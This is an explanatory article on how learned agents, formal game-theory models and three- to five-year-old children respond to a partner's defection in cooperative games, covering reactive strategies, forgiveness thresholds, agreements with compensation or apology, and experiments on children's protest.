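# How learned cooperative agents respond when a partner defects: keeping a commitment or retaliating

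## What keeping a commitment and retaliating mean, and how to tell them apart

In the study of cooperation, a defection is an action that benefits whoever takes it at the expense of a cooperating partner. A seller defects by shipping faulty goods after the buyer has paid, and a flatmate defects by skipping a turn at the washing-up. Economists, biologists and psychologists have long studied how the injured party responds. The same question now applies to computer programs, since some of them learn to cooperate with each other and with people.

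Two answers get most of the attention. The injured party can go on doing what it agreed to do, which is commitment keeping, or it can answer the defection with a defection of its own, which is retaliation in kind. The words suggest opposite characters. In an experiment, though, all that anyone sees is a sequence of moves, and very different agents can produce the same sequence. A program with no means of registering its partner's moves will cooperate after a defection as reliably as the most loyal friend. (For software, both terms describe patterns of behaviour and imply nothing about feelings.)

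"Learned" covers several processes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. A gradient learner computes which small change to its own strategy would raise its payoff fastest and makes that change. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) study populations of gradient learners in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. These learners are selfish, and they are short-sighted because they make only local changes. A language model's behavior comes from training on a large body of text and from further training, and the game is usually described in its prompt. Its response to a defection therefore need not come from experience of the game's payoffs.

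### The prisoner's dilemma and reactive strategies

Much of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, without talking first, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in the computer tournament he organised in 1980, and Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used them when they had language models play the game in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*.

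The payoffs must meet two conditions. First, defecting against a cooperator (5) must yield more than mutual cooperation (3), which must yield more than mutual defection (1), which must yield more than cooperating with a defector (0). Each player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Second, 5 plus 0 must be less than twice 3. Otherwise, two players who met repeatedly could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every time.

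In the repeated game, the same pair plays many rounds and adds up the points. A selfish player who knows which round is the last has no reason to cooperate in it, so experimenters often leave the number of rounds uncertain. Singh and colleagues ran one version with 50 announced rounds and another with a 5% chance of ending after each round.

In a repeated game, a player's strategy can depend on the whole history of play. A reactive strategy uses only the partner's last move, and two probabilities describe it completely: p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The agent's forgiveness is q. Written as (p, q), always-cooperate is (1, 1) and always-defect is (0, 0). Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection,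 so its q is above zero.

Wolfe and Plotkin call the difference r = p − q the degree of reciprocity. It measures how strongly an agent's action depends on what the partner just did. If the partner cooperates in a fraction x of all rounds, the agent will cooperate in a fraction q + rx in the long run. For example, an agent with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 cooperates 60% of the time with a partner who cooperates in half the rounds, and 90% of the time with a partner who always cooperates. Tit-for-tat has the highest possible value, r = 1. Always-cooperate and always-defect both have r = 0, so r does not measure how much an agent cooperates overall.

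Outside the laboratory, an injured party has more than two options. It can withdraw and stop dealing with the defector, without trying to harm it. It can also protest, or sanction the defector by acting to lower its payoff, even at some cost to itself. Tomasello (2020), in *The moral psychology of obligation*, groups these responses under two terms from evolutionary biology: partner choice, where individuals look for better partners, and partner control, where they try to improve the partner they have. Punishment is the most common form of partner control in the evolutionary literature. Tomasello describes protest as a human addition that gives the offender a chance to change her behavior voluntarily.

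The standard game has no separate move for any of these, so an agent must use defection for all of them. Against a partner who keeps defecting, switching from cooperation to defection raises the agent's payoff from 0 to 1 and cuts the partner's from 5 to 1. An agent that defects to protect itself makes the same move as one that defects to hurt the partner. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to add a feature to the game, such as an exit, a fine that also takes points from the punisher, or a channel for messages.

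### One defection, ten rounds

Suppose a player and its partner cooperate for four rounds and have 12 points each, and then the partner defects in round 5. The totals after ten rounds depend on the player's rule and on whether the partner plays tit-for-tat and slipped once or has stopped cooperating for good. Under grim, the third rule in the table, the player cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the game.

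| The player's rule | Single slip by a tit-for-tat partner (player / partner) | Partner defects from round 5 on (player / partner) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 27 / 32 | 12 / 42 |
| Tit-for-tat | 27 / 27 | 17 / 22 |
| Grim | 21 / 21 | 17 / 22 |

After a single slip by the partner, the unconditional cooperator loses points only in round 5. The partner copies its cooperation in round 6, and both return to 3 points a round. A tit-for-tat player instead defects in round 6 to answer round 5, the partner defects in round 7 to answer round 6, and each alternates between 5 and 0 points until the end. This averages 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. The two strategies tie at 27 only because of the game's length. Over twelve rounds, the cooperator would finish with 33 and the tit-for-tat player with 32.

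If the defection is permanent, the partner scores 5 points against the cooperator in every remaining round. Tit-for-tat loses less than the cooperator, scoring 17 points instead of 12, and it reduces the partner's gain by much more than those 5 points.

When the player chooses its move for round 6, it has seen its partner cooperate four times and defect once. That history doesn't show whether the defection was a slip or the start of a lasting change, so forgiving and retaliating are both guesses about which it was. An observer who sees only round 6 can tell which response the player chose, but not why.

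In a forced-defection test, the experimenter overrides or scripts the partner so that it defects at a chosen moment, such as round 5, and records what the agent does next. Singh and colleagues used a version of this test with language models. They switched the partner's strategy mid-game and tracked how the model's cooperation rate changed. They also defined two events that any such test can count. The agent forgives a defection if it cooperates in the very next round, and retaliates if it defects in that round. The share of the partner's defections that the agent forgives is an estimate of q.

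In ordinary play the same count is harder to interpret, because many of the partner's defections are responses to the agent's earlier moves. Forcing the defection removes that problem but creates a smaller one, which is that the scores can mislead. If the scripted partner cooperates from round 6 onward whatever the agent does, the ten-round totals are 27 for the unconditional cooperator, 29 for tit-for-tat and 37 for grim, since the script never retaliates. The moves are therefore better evidence than the scores in this kind of test.

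### Three meanings of a commitment

Whether a retaliating agent has broken a commitment depends on what the commitment was. An unconditional commitment is a promise to cooperate whatever the partner does, so defecting in round 6 breaks it. A conditional commitment holds only as long as the partner does its part, so a breach (a defection that violates an agreement or an announcement) releases the injured party. A joint commitment belongs to both parties, and neither can dissolve it alone.

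Philosophers disagree about whether a breach by one side releases the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sorts theories of promising by the source of the obligation: a power to bind oneself, a social convention, the expectations a promise creates, or a joint commitment. Thomas Hobbes, whom it places largely among the conventionalists, comes close to the conditional meaning. He held that any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant if neither side has yet performed and no authority can enforce it. The suspicion must rest on something new, because a fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse them from performing. A defection in round 5 would seem to meet that condition easily. Hobbes thought the covenant stood if an authority had the power to compel performance.

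Other views make it harder to be released from a promise. A common assumption is that the recipient of a promise can release the person who made it. Molina describes a tradition that goes further and gives the recipient exclusive authority over the promised matter. Oddly, this means that if two people promise each other to cooperate and one defects, the victim would need the defector's permission to stop cooperating, because the defector is still the recipient of the victim's promise.

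The simplest solution is to build the condition into the promise. Salice and Massin (2025), in *So Close and Yet So Far*, distinguish promises that take effect only if some event occurs, such as a promise to walk the dog if it rains, from promises that bind unconditionally. "I will cooperate as long as you do" fits the conditional form. They also suggest that many promises that sound unconditional are tacitly conditional, although the condition they mean is the other person's acceptance.

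Contract law takes a middle position. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, a breach always gives the injured party a claim to damages, but only sometimes the right to terminate, and it does not end the contract automatically.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gives the fullest account of the joint meaning of commitment. Her *Joint Commitment* (2015) begins with personal decisions. Someone who decides to have lunch at a certain café and absent-mindedly walks the other way has made an error by her own standard, but she can remove that standard by changing her mind. A joint commitment arises when two people openly express their readiness for it, as when one asks "Shall we dance?" and the other agrees. Neither can then rescind it alone, unless they have a special understanding that allows it. Each also gains the standing to demand that the other conform and to rebuke the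 other for failing to. On this account, an agreement is a joint commitment to endorse a plan of action.

A defection therefore does not dissolve the commitment, because neither the defector nor the victim can do that alone. It is less clear what the victim should do next. Gilbert describes each party's share as promoting the commitment's fulfilment as well as possible in conjunction with what the others do, and cooperating alone may not promote it once the other party has stopped. Her account most directly supports protesting. It gives no firm prediction about round 6 of a game without messages, though it counts against quietly treating the deal as over.

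Salice and Massin reject Gilbert's claim that promises are joint commitments, partly because some promises seem to bind without being accepted. For example, a woman who tells her flatmate that she promises to go for a run at five owes him the run even if he goes on with the dishes and says nothing. Salice and Massin agree with Gilbert that the person who promised cannot get out of it alone. *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments* argues that unexpected events can dissolve a joint commitment. If a partner's defection counts as such an event, the joint meaning comes close to the conditional one. There is also disagreement about how common joint commitments are, and *intuitions about joint commitment* reports conflicting intuitions about whether acting together involves one at all.

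Commitment is hardest to read from behaviour under its conditional meaning, because retaliation then breaks no commitment. Tit-for-tat does exactly what "I will cooperate as long as you do" promises, and it is also the most retaliatory of the reactive strategies that always return cooperation. Grim keeps the same commitment but treats a single defection as a permanent release from it. Tomasello argues that tit-for-tat reciprocity creates no normative bond between partners, and so cannot explain why people feel that they owe each other anything. He may well be right about people, but a record of cooperations and defections will not show whether such a bond lies behind the moves.

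### Why forgiveness is not enough, and what to check

The obvious measure of commitment keeping is q, the probability that an agent cooperates straight after its partner defects. But other kinds of agent can have an equally high q, including one that ignores its partner. Always-cooperate has q = 1, but like always-defect, which has q = 0, it makes the same move whatever its partner does.

The other agent never met a defector while it was learning. In the payoff gradient that Wolfe and Plotkin derive, the component that changes q is proportional to how often the partner defects. If the partner never defects, that component is zero and q stays at its initial value. (Their own model includes a small rate of error in every strategy, so there the component becomes very small but not zero.) An agent trained among steady cooperators could therefore show high forgiveness or none in its first forced-defection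 test, and training would not have shaped the response in either case.

One of three further checks is whether an agreement changes the response. The experimenter keeps the payoffs and the scripted defection the same and varies only whether the two parties agreed beforehand to cooperate. The two numbers that define a reactive strategy don't depend on an agreement, so any reliable difference means that the agent is using something else. More forgiveness after an agreement is evidence of commitment keeping, while less forgiveness means that the agent responds more harshly to a breach than to a defection without a prior agreement.

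A rise might also occur simply because talk of an agreement makes an agent friendlier in general. Tomasello considers this explanation for three-year-olds, who wait for a delayed partner more often after agreeing to play together than when playing side by side. He finds it unconvincing, largely because children also appeal to rules when they protest that a partner has failed to do his part.

Another test is whether the agent responds differently when its partner defects unintentionally. According to Tomasello, children protest when a partner who knows his role fails to play it, but not when the partner fails out of ignorance. An agent that treats the two alike may be reacting only to the lost points. The test is fair only if the agent can find out why the defection happened. It can't learn this from a record of moves alone, as with the single slip in round 5, so the experimenter has to supply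 the information, for example by showing both the move the partner chose and the move the game carried out. An unconditional cooperator won't respond differently in this test either, so the test is most useful for agents that sometimes retaliate.

The last check is whether the agent resumes cooperating when the partner does. Tit-for-tat resumes one round after the partner, and grim never resumes. An agent with a conditional commitment might also withhold cooperation until the two make a new agreement, if it took the breach to have ended the old one. Resuming does not prove that a commitment existed, since tit-for-tat also resumes, but it does rule out that the agent has just settled on defection as the best reply to this partner. An agent that keeps learning during the test may resume slowly, because it has to unlearn what the defections taught it. The script should therefore keep the partner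 cooperating for several rounds. A single round is not enough, since two tit-for-tat players who are alternately retaliating each cooperate every second round.

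## What formal models predict, with and without agreements

As in the ten-round example, a single mistake makes two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this pattern as a deadlock that the pair is unlikely to leave.

Only another mistake can change the pattern. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both return to steady cooperation, but if the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both go on defecting until someone slips again. Over a long game, each player cooperates in half of all rounds on average. The formula q + rx for an agent's long-run cooperation gives the same figure. Two players with the same rule cooperate at the same rate x, so x = q + rx, or x = q/(1 − r). A 1% error rate turns tit-for-tat into p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, so r is 0.98 and x is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. An error rate of one in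 a million also gives 0.5, because rarer mistakes disrupt cooperation less often but also restore it less often.

Generous tit-for-tat ends the feud by chance. In each round of the alternation, exactly one player is responding to a defection. With probability q, that player cooperates anyway, which restores mutual cooperation. At q = 0.5, the disturbance lasts two rounds on average, counting the mistake itself. With p = 0.99, two such players cooperate in about 98% of rounds.

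But an agent that forgives too often gives its partner a reason to defect. In the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up c to give its partner a larger benefit b, and a defector does neither. Against a generous player who forgives a fraction q of defections, someone who always defects earns an average of bq a round, while someone who always cooperates earns b − c. Defecting therefore earns more once q exceeds 1 − c/b. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the exact limit for reactive strategies, which can sustain full cooperation only if they always cooperate after the partner cooperates (p = 1) and q is at most 1 − c/b. If b = 1, a player can safely forgive up to half of all defections when c = 0.5 and up to nine in ten when c = 0.1.

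Glynatsi and colleagues extend the limit to players who remember several of their partner's moves. If a player counts the defections among the last n moves, its probability of cooperating has to fall by c/(nb) for each one. With n = 2 and the same payoffs, it can cooperate with probability 0.75 after one defection and 0.5 after two. Its response to a single defection is milder than a reactive player's but lasts longer, since each defection stays in memory for two rounds. Tit-for-two-tats breaks the limit because it defects only after two defections in a row. A partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting never triggers it, and earns 0.75 a round instead of the 0.5 it would earn by always cooperating.

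Other repairs also use the player's own last move. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) discusses win-stay-lose-shift, a rule that repeats the player's last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. If two players use this rule and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, do badly, and then switch back to cooperating. However, a permanent defector can exploit the rule every second round. The paper proposes mixing tit-for-tat with its opposite to correct mistakes while avoiding repeated exploitation.

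Forgiveness doesn't always win when mistakes are possible. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies competition among simple strategies in a noisy game where players take turns. Depending on the error rate and the payoffs, the population ended up with constant defection, grim, or a cooperative mixture led by a strategy called Forgiver. Grim counts as uncooperative here because a single mistake sets off permanent defection.

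### When a selfish learner gains by cooperating more

Wolfe and Plotkin use the donation game to study whether selfish learners would ever arrive at a strategy that can sustain cooperation. Their central result, which takes only a few lines to derive, is a threshold on the partner's degree of reciprocity.

Suppose a learner cooperates in a fraction x of rounds and its partner in a fraction y. The learner's average payoff per round is then by − cx. If the partner plays a reactive strategy with forgiveness q and degree of reciprocity r, its cooperation depends on the learner's: y = q + rx. Substituting this into the payoff gives

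payoff = bq + (br − c)x.

The first term depends only on the partner. The second grows with the learner's own cooperation if br is greater than c, that is, if the partner's r is greater than c/b. For each extra unit of cooperation, the learner loses c and gains br, because the partner returns only a fraction r of that cooperation.

With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. The three partners in this table differ only in how readily they forgive.

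| Partner's (p, q) | Partner's r | Learner's payoff if it always defects | Learner's payoff if it always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A learner gains by cooperating more with the first partner and less with the third, and it has no reason to change its behavior with the second.

The learner can change x only by adjusting its own p and q, and raising either one raises x. Both therefore rise when the partner's r is above c/b and fall when it is below. Strong enough retaliation by its partners makes this kind of learner more forgiving, while partners who let defections pass make it less forgiving, which complicates reading forgiveness as a sign of character.

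### How forgiveness collapses and sometimes returns

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 such learners, each starting with a random p and q. At every step each learner played all the others, and then they all adjusted their strategies at once, with each learner's learning rate setting how far it moved. Every learner in one population had a rate of 0.2, while the rates in the other varied evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average. The payoffs were b = 1 and c = 0.5, and the error rate was one in a thousand.

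Cooperation fell at first in both populations. When p and q are random, only about one partner in eight has an r above 0.5, and the average r is zero. Cooperating less therefore benefited every learner, whatever its strategy, and p and q both fell. Before long every learner in both populations had the lowest forgiveness the model allows, which Wolfe and Plotkin call the collapse of forgiveness.

The difference was in how far p, the willingness to return cooperation, fell. Once most partners defect nearly all the time, a learner rarely has a cooperative move to respond to, so changing p barely affects its payoff. Against a population of pure defectors, q (forgiveness) falls 999 times as fast as p. In the varied population, the fast learners had already lost both by the time most partners were defecting, while some slow learners still had nearly the high p they started with. These slow learners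 then lost their forgiveness but kept their high p, which left them close to tit-for-tat. When all learners had the same learning rate, they kept a higher p on average, but none kept one as high as these slow learners did.

That small group decided the outcome because its r was well above 0.5, so others earned more by cooperating with its members, and p began to rise across the varied population. As more learners passed the threshold, forgiveness began to raise payoffs again too. After 5,800 steps every learner had the highest possible p, and the average q was 0.41. The population then drifted slowly towards generous tit-for-tat with q just under 0.5 (1 − c/b minus the error rate). Generous tit-for-tat earns almost 0.5 a round, while the population with equal learning rates went to always-defect, where everyone's payoff is close to zero.

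Wolfe and Plotkin checked that the outcome depended on the state of the population after the collapse. They gave the varied population equal, low learning rates from that point on, and it still reached generous tit-for-tat. Giving the other population varied rates at the same stage did not prevent defection.

At the end point, each learner's r equals c/b, so no learner can gain by changing. If forgiveness rises above that level, a learner can gain by exploiting others. This happened in the simulation as the average q approached 0.5. One learner lowered its p and began to exploit the rest, and most of the others became slightly less forgiving in response.

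The equilibrium is fragile when all learning rates are equal. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population displaced from it to a slightly higher common q never returns, and in a simulation a shift of one millionth sent the population towards defection. They also ran 500 simulations for each kind of population, with shocks of random size and direction. Populations with varied learning rates always returned to the highest p, while those with equal rates never did.

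The evidence for the cooperative ending is weaker than the evidence for the uncooperative one. A proof guarantees that populations meeting a certain condition end in always-defect, and the population with equal learning rates met that condition by step 1,900. No proof covers the whole route to generous tit-for-tat, and the main simulation hadn't fully settled when it stopped after 25,000 steps. Wolfe and Plotkin continued it with a weighted sample of 125 learners for ten billion further updates, which brought the learners very close to generous tit-for-tat.

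When the benefit was too small relative to the cost, no spread of learning rates tested produced cooperation, and with only ten learners the result varied from run to run. Different learning rates aren't strictly necessary for cooperation, because adding a little random noise to the updates also led a population with equal rates to a strategy like generous tit-for-tat. But two noisy learners still ended up defecting, so an experiment with a single pair may give a different result from one with a population.

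These results make a forced-defection test hard to interpret without knowing the training history. The same learner in the varied population would forgive almost no defections for thousands of steps, and about half of them later. The learners have no agreement, and the game's payoffs determine the final level of forgiveness.

### Agreements with compensation for a breach

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) adds agreements to the repeated donation game. Before the first round, a player can propose that both cooperate in every round. The proposer pays a set-up cost, which the two players share if both propose. Some players never propose but accept when someone else does, and others refuse every agreement. The agreement ends when either player defects, and a player who defects must compensate its partner.

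Each player also has a fixed move, cooperate or defect, for when an agreement is in force, and a rule for playing when none is. That rule can be always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat or reverse tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of what the partner last did. This rule applies both when the players never made an agreement and when a defection has ended one.

The main results use a benefit of 2, a cost of 1, a set-up cost of 0.25 and compensation of 4, and games last ten rounds on average. Players sometimes make the opposite of their intended move, so honest partners can lose an agreement too. If each makes a mistake in 10% of rounds, their agreement has a 0.81 probability of surviving each round and covers about 3.7 of the ten rounds on average. At a 1% error rate, it covers about 8.5.

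Players can also refuse to go on, which earns them zero for all remaining rounds. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues compared four scenarios, in which players stopped only if they had no agreement, only after a breach, in both cases, or in neither.

The most successful players proposed an agreement and cooperated for as long as it lasted. Where play continued after a breach, the best of them then defected in every remaining round, and they dominated even when mistakes were common. Where a breach ended the game, proposers remained competitive only at error rates below about 10%. When players could choose between the four scenarios, those who played on after a breach and defected still did best, though in a few cases tit-for-tat did best instead.

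Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this revenge, and it did not reduce cooperation overall. When play continued in every case, players cooperated about 60% of the time and defected about 40%. This was the highest cooperation rate of the four scenarios if unplayed rounds count as failures to cooperate. Stopping play reduced defections, largely because it left many rounds unplayed.

So agreements made the response to a defection harsher. In the same model without agreements, tit-for-tat was the most important strategy when mistakes were rare. A plausible reason for the difference is that an agreement already secures cooperation between honest players, so tit-for-tat adds less. Tit-for-tat still cooperates in the first round, so it loses that round to any defector who refuses to make an agreement.

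The successful player, like grim, considers itself permanently released from its commitment after one breach by its partner. Players who kept cooperating after a breach also competed in the model and failed, which is evidence against keeping a commitment after a partner breaks it, at least under these payoffs.

"Revenge" is a loose name for this behaviour, however, because the player follows the same rule after a breach whoever was responsible. A player who breaks the agreement by accident pays the compensation and then defects for the rest of the game against a partner who did nothing wrong. In the scenario where players continue without an agreement, the same player also defects against anyone who rejected its proposal.

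Withdrawal also has little chance to succeed in this model. Mutual defection and stopping both earn zero in the donation game, so defecting is hardly ever worse than leaving, and it is better whenever the partner cooperates. In real life, someone who leaves can often find another partner. The model omits that option, which may explain much of the advantage of defecting over withdrawing.

In their review of this work, *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) report that penalties such as this compensation have to be high enough to make agreements worthwhile, but that raising them beyond roughly the set-up cost plus the benefit of cooperation brings no further gain. If that rule carries over to the repeated game, compensation of 2.25 would have been enough, well below the model's value of 4.

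### What an apology has to cost

Ending a good partnership over an accidental defection is wasteful, so Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues let a player who defects apologise by making a payment to its partner. In the basic version, the partner always accepts and the agreement continues. Forgiveness here means continuing the agreement after a payment, unlike q, where the injured party receives nothing.

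Players who cooperated, apologised for their mistakes and forgave others did best when the payment for an apology was more than the cost of cooperating and less than the compensation for a breach, which is between 1 and 4 with the values above. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call an apology in this range sincere, though the model includes only the payment, not what the player feels.

The lower limit is the cost of cooperating. A player saves that cost by defecting, so an apology has to cost more than that for honesty to earn more than cheating. Suppose a cheat defects and apologises in every round, and an honest partner keeps forgiving. If an apology costs 0.5, the cheat receives the benefit of 2 and pays 0.5, for a net gain of 1.5 a round, while the partner loses 0.5. Two honest players would earn 1 each, so the cheat earns more by defecting. If an apology costs 2, the cheat nets nothing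 and the partner gains 1.

When apologies cost too little, cheats of this kind took over, and cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone achieved. A free apology is the same as forgiveness without an apology, and it helped only when the benefit of cooperating was large relative to the cost. This fits the limit on generosity in the game without agreements, because forgiving every defection for nothing means q = 1, which is above 1 − c/b for any payoffs.

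The upper limit on the cost of an apology is less strict. With a 10% error rate and play continuing after a breach, apologising players dominated until an apology cost about 7, well above the compensation of 4. Beyond that, revenge took over again. Honest partners may be able to sustain expensive apologies because they make mistakes equally often, so the payments between them roughly cancel out over time.

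In a further version, players differed in how much they offered when apologising and in the minimum they required to forgive. Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly. Apology mattered more when mistakes were frequent and less when cooperating brought little benefit.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, revisited these results with a method that lets several strategies coexist, whereas the earlier analysis had assumed that one strategy takes over the whole population before the next appears. In repeated games, players who accept agreements but never pay to set one up made it harder for honest proposers to succeed, and when apologies were too cheap, defecting acceptors took over. Costly apologies remained valuable. The study is less informative about revenge, because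 players outside an agreement could only always cooperate or always defect, which ruled out tit-for-tat.

### Agreements backed by reputation

Compensation works only if someone can make the defector pay. Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, ask whether a public promise can support cooperation without enforced compensation. In their model, randomly paired players play the prisoner's dilemma once. Before playing, each decides whether to offer a joint commitment to cooperate. The commitment exists only if both offer it. Everyone then knows about it, and making it slightly reduces both players' payoffs.

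If there was a commitment, all players afterwards judge what the two did, sometimes misperceiving a move. They think well of a player who cooperated and badly of one who defected. They make no judgement if there was no commitment.

Krellner and Han compared nine strategies. The most successful one offers a commitment only to partners it considers good, cooperates if there is a commitment and defects if there isn't. When the benefit was 5.5 and cooperating and making the commitment each cost 1, this strategy had a 97% chance of eventually spreading from a single player to a whole population of 100 in which the others never committed or cooperated, compared with 1% by pure chance. In their standard setting, players cooperated more than 70% of the time for almost all benefits greater than the two costs combined.

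Careful players never succeed completely, because they sometimes misperceive honest partners and turn them away. In an honest population, players who commit with anyone therefore do slightly better. As these trusting players spread, they attract players who commit and then defect. The careful players gain ground again once such cheats become common.

Defecting within a commitment damages a player's reputation, even if the partner also defected. This doesn't penalize retaliation, because both players move at the same time and neither can be responding to the other's defection. A victim who cooperated keeps its good reputation. When it meets the defector again, it can decline to commit and then defect without damaging its reputation, and so can other players who saw the breach.

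A player can therefore retaliate without blame as long as it first refuses an agreement. Under the same rule, in a commitment that lasted many rounds, a victim who defected while the commitment still stood would look as bad as the player who broke it first. Krellner and Han's one-round game does not include this case, which matters most for telling commitment keeping from retaliation.

Older reputation models deal with justified defection differently. Under a rule called image scoring, observers disapprove of every defection, so a player who punishes a defector by defecting loses its good reputation. Under another rule, called staying, observers ignore what a player does to someone they consider bad. This protects the punisher only if observers agree about who is bad. If Ann defects against Bob because she saw him cheat, but Carol still thinks well of him, Carol will blame Ann. Krellner and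 Han avoid this problem by making judgements depend on whether there was a commitment, which everyone in their model knows without error. They acknowledge that cooperation might be less stable if some players missed an interaction or were wrong about whether a commitment existed.

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) supports the idea that defecting against a defector should carry no penalty. Its players see a few of a new partner's past moves before playing. When they could see only what the partner had done to people who cooperated, cooperation was possible in every version of the prisoner's dilemma. When they saw both sides' moves, cooperation survived only if the gain from a one-sided defection was less than half the victim's loss. Axelrod's payoffs don't meet this condition, because the defector gains 2 points (from 3 to 5) and the victim loses 3. Seeing both sides'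 moves makes cooperation harder because a player who sees a partner defect against a defector learns that this partner may well defect again, and so has reason to defect first.

### What these models leave out

Both agreement models include only a few strategies, which the researchers chose in advance. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' 2015 model has at most 20 before apologies are added, and Krellner and Han's has nine. Players in these models cannot protest, or propose a new agreement to the same partner midway through a repeated game. Only an apology distinguishes an accidental breach from a deliberate one, and cheats can also give up some payoff to apologize. A milder response to a breach might have done better than revenge, but the models tested only the responses the researchers had included.

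The strategies also spread by imitation. A player compares its payoff with another player's and may copy that player's entire strategy, which is more likely the more the other player's payoff exceeds its own. Occasionally a new strategy appears at random. No player adjusts how forgiving it is after a bad experience. When revenge spreads in such a population, it has earned more than the alternatives around it, but an individual learner that changes its behaviour in small steps might never learn to retaliate.

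Wolfe and Plotkin's comparison with earlier work suggests that this difference matters. When players imitate each other and have only three strategies (always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat), rare random changes keep the population cycling between cooperation and defection. Gradient learners with varied learning rates settle on generous tit-for-tat instead. But they also choose from a continuous range of strategies rather than just three, so the way they learn may not explain the whole contrast.

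Wolfe and Plotkin's learners adjust individually, but they cannot make agreements. The model also gives them the exact change that would increase their payoff most against the whole population, whereas a program trained in a simulated environment usually has to estimate this from its own experience. None of these models combines individual learning with agreements, so they don't test whether individual learners would come to take revenge for a breach, as the imitators do.

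## Experiments with children whose partner breaks off

Young children readily complain to a partner who breaks a deal, which the players in the agreement models could not do. The psychologist Michael Tomasello bases his account of obligation partly on what children complain about. He argues that people come to owe each other something when they act as a joint agent, a "we" whose members depend on each other for the result.

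Both partners in a "we" know what each role requires. The same standard applies to anyone in a given role, and the partners set up the arrangement together, so one who falls short can't dismiss the other's complaint as a private wish. Tomasello thinks this is why an obligation feels like pressure, since people want to remain good partners in their own eyes as well as in the eyes of others.

In Tomasello's account, the wronged partner first protests the breach. The offender can then apologise, or offer an excuse or a justification, any of which shows that she still accepts the standard she failed to meet. If she does nothing, she damages her standing as a partner and others may drop her. Tomasello traces this back to early humans, who had to work together to get food and would die if excluded. Experiments with children can't test that history, but they can test whether children treat a partner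 who has agreed to something differently from one who hasn't. Tomasello expects this difference to appear at about age three.

### Protest depends on why the partner stopped

Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2017), in *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, ran what amounts to a forced-defection test. In the study, 144 three-year-olds agreed, in pairs, to play a game together. Partway through, one of three things interrupted the game: one child deliberately failed to do her part (as the researchers had arranged), one child did not know how to play, or the apparatus broke. When the partner defected deliberately, children protested, became upset and later told on her. When the partner seemed not to know the game, they taught her. When the apparatus broke, they blamed the apparatus.

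The interruption spoiled the game in all three cases, so the children weren't reacting only to the loss. Their response depended on the partner's intention, which the test with unintentional defections is meant to detect. But every pair had made an agreement, so the experiment can't show whether the agreement itself mattered.

Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello (2017), in *Young children mostly keep, and expect others to keep, their promises*, instead varied whether the partner made a promise. In the study, 40 three-year-olds and 40 five-year-olds helped a puppet pull a rope to bring stickers within the puppet's reach. The puppet first promised half of the children that it would share the stickers equally, and only asked the others for help. In both groups, it then announced that it would keep all the stickers, and the researchers recorded how the child protested over the next 30 seconds.

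The promise hardly changed how often children protested, but it did change what they said. Three-year-olds protested in 40% of trials after a promise and 42% without one. Five-year-olds protested in 47% of trials after a promise and 33% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Children who had heard no promise mostly complained that they had no stickers, or asked for some. Only children who had heard the promise referred to it, with remarks such as "You promised it to me". A quarter of the three-year-olds and half of the five-year-olds in that group did this at least once.

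A simpler explanation is that only these children had heard anyone talk about sharing, so only they had such words to repeat. Kanngiesser and colleagues reply that three-year-olds expect equal shares after this kind of joint work anyway. That explains why both groups were equally dissatisfied, but it doesn't quite show that the children regarded the promise as binding. Remarks that the puppet *must* keep its word would be better evidence, but children made them in fewer than one trial in ten. Still, a researcher who had only counted protests would have concluded that the promise made no difference.

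A commitment can also end without a breach if the other party agrees to end it. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), in *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, tested whether children understand this with 144 participants. Half were about three and a half years old and half about five and a half. Each child agreed with a puppet to collect beads for bracelets. The apparatus had three large containers of ten beads each, which two players had to empty together, and ten single beads that a child could reach alone.

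The puppet left while the child was holding up one of the large containers. In one version it walked out without a word, in another it said it had forgotten something and had to go, and in a third it gave the same reason and asked whether that was okay. The researchers excluded six children from the analysis of the third version because they did not say yes. The table gives the share of three-year-olds, then of five-year-olds, who responded in each way.

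| How the puppet left | Child protested | Child wanted an adult to scold the puppet | Child said the puppet deserved a bracelet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a word | 83% / 42% | 50% / 75% | 67% / 46% |
| After giving notice | 38% / 17% | 67% / 58% | 75% / 50% |
| With the child's permission | 8% / 8% | 25% / 17% | 92% / 79% |

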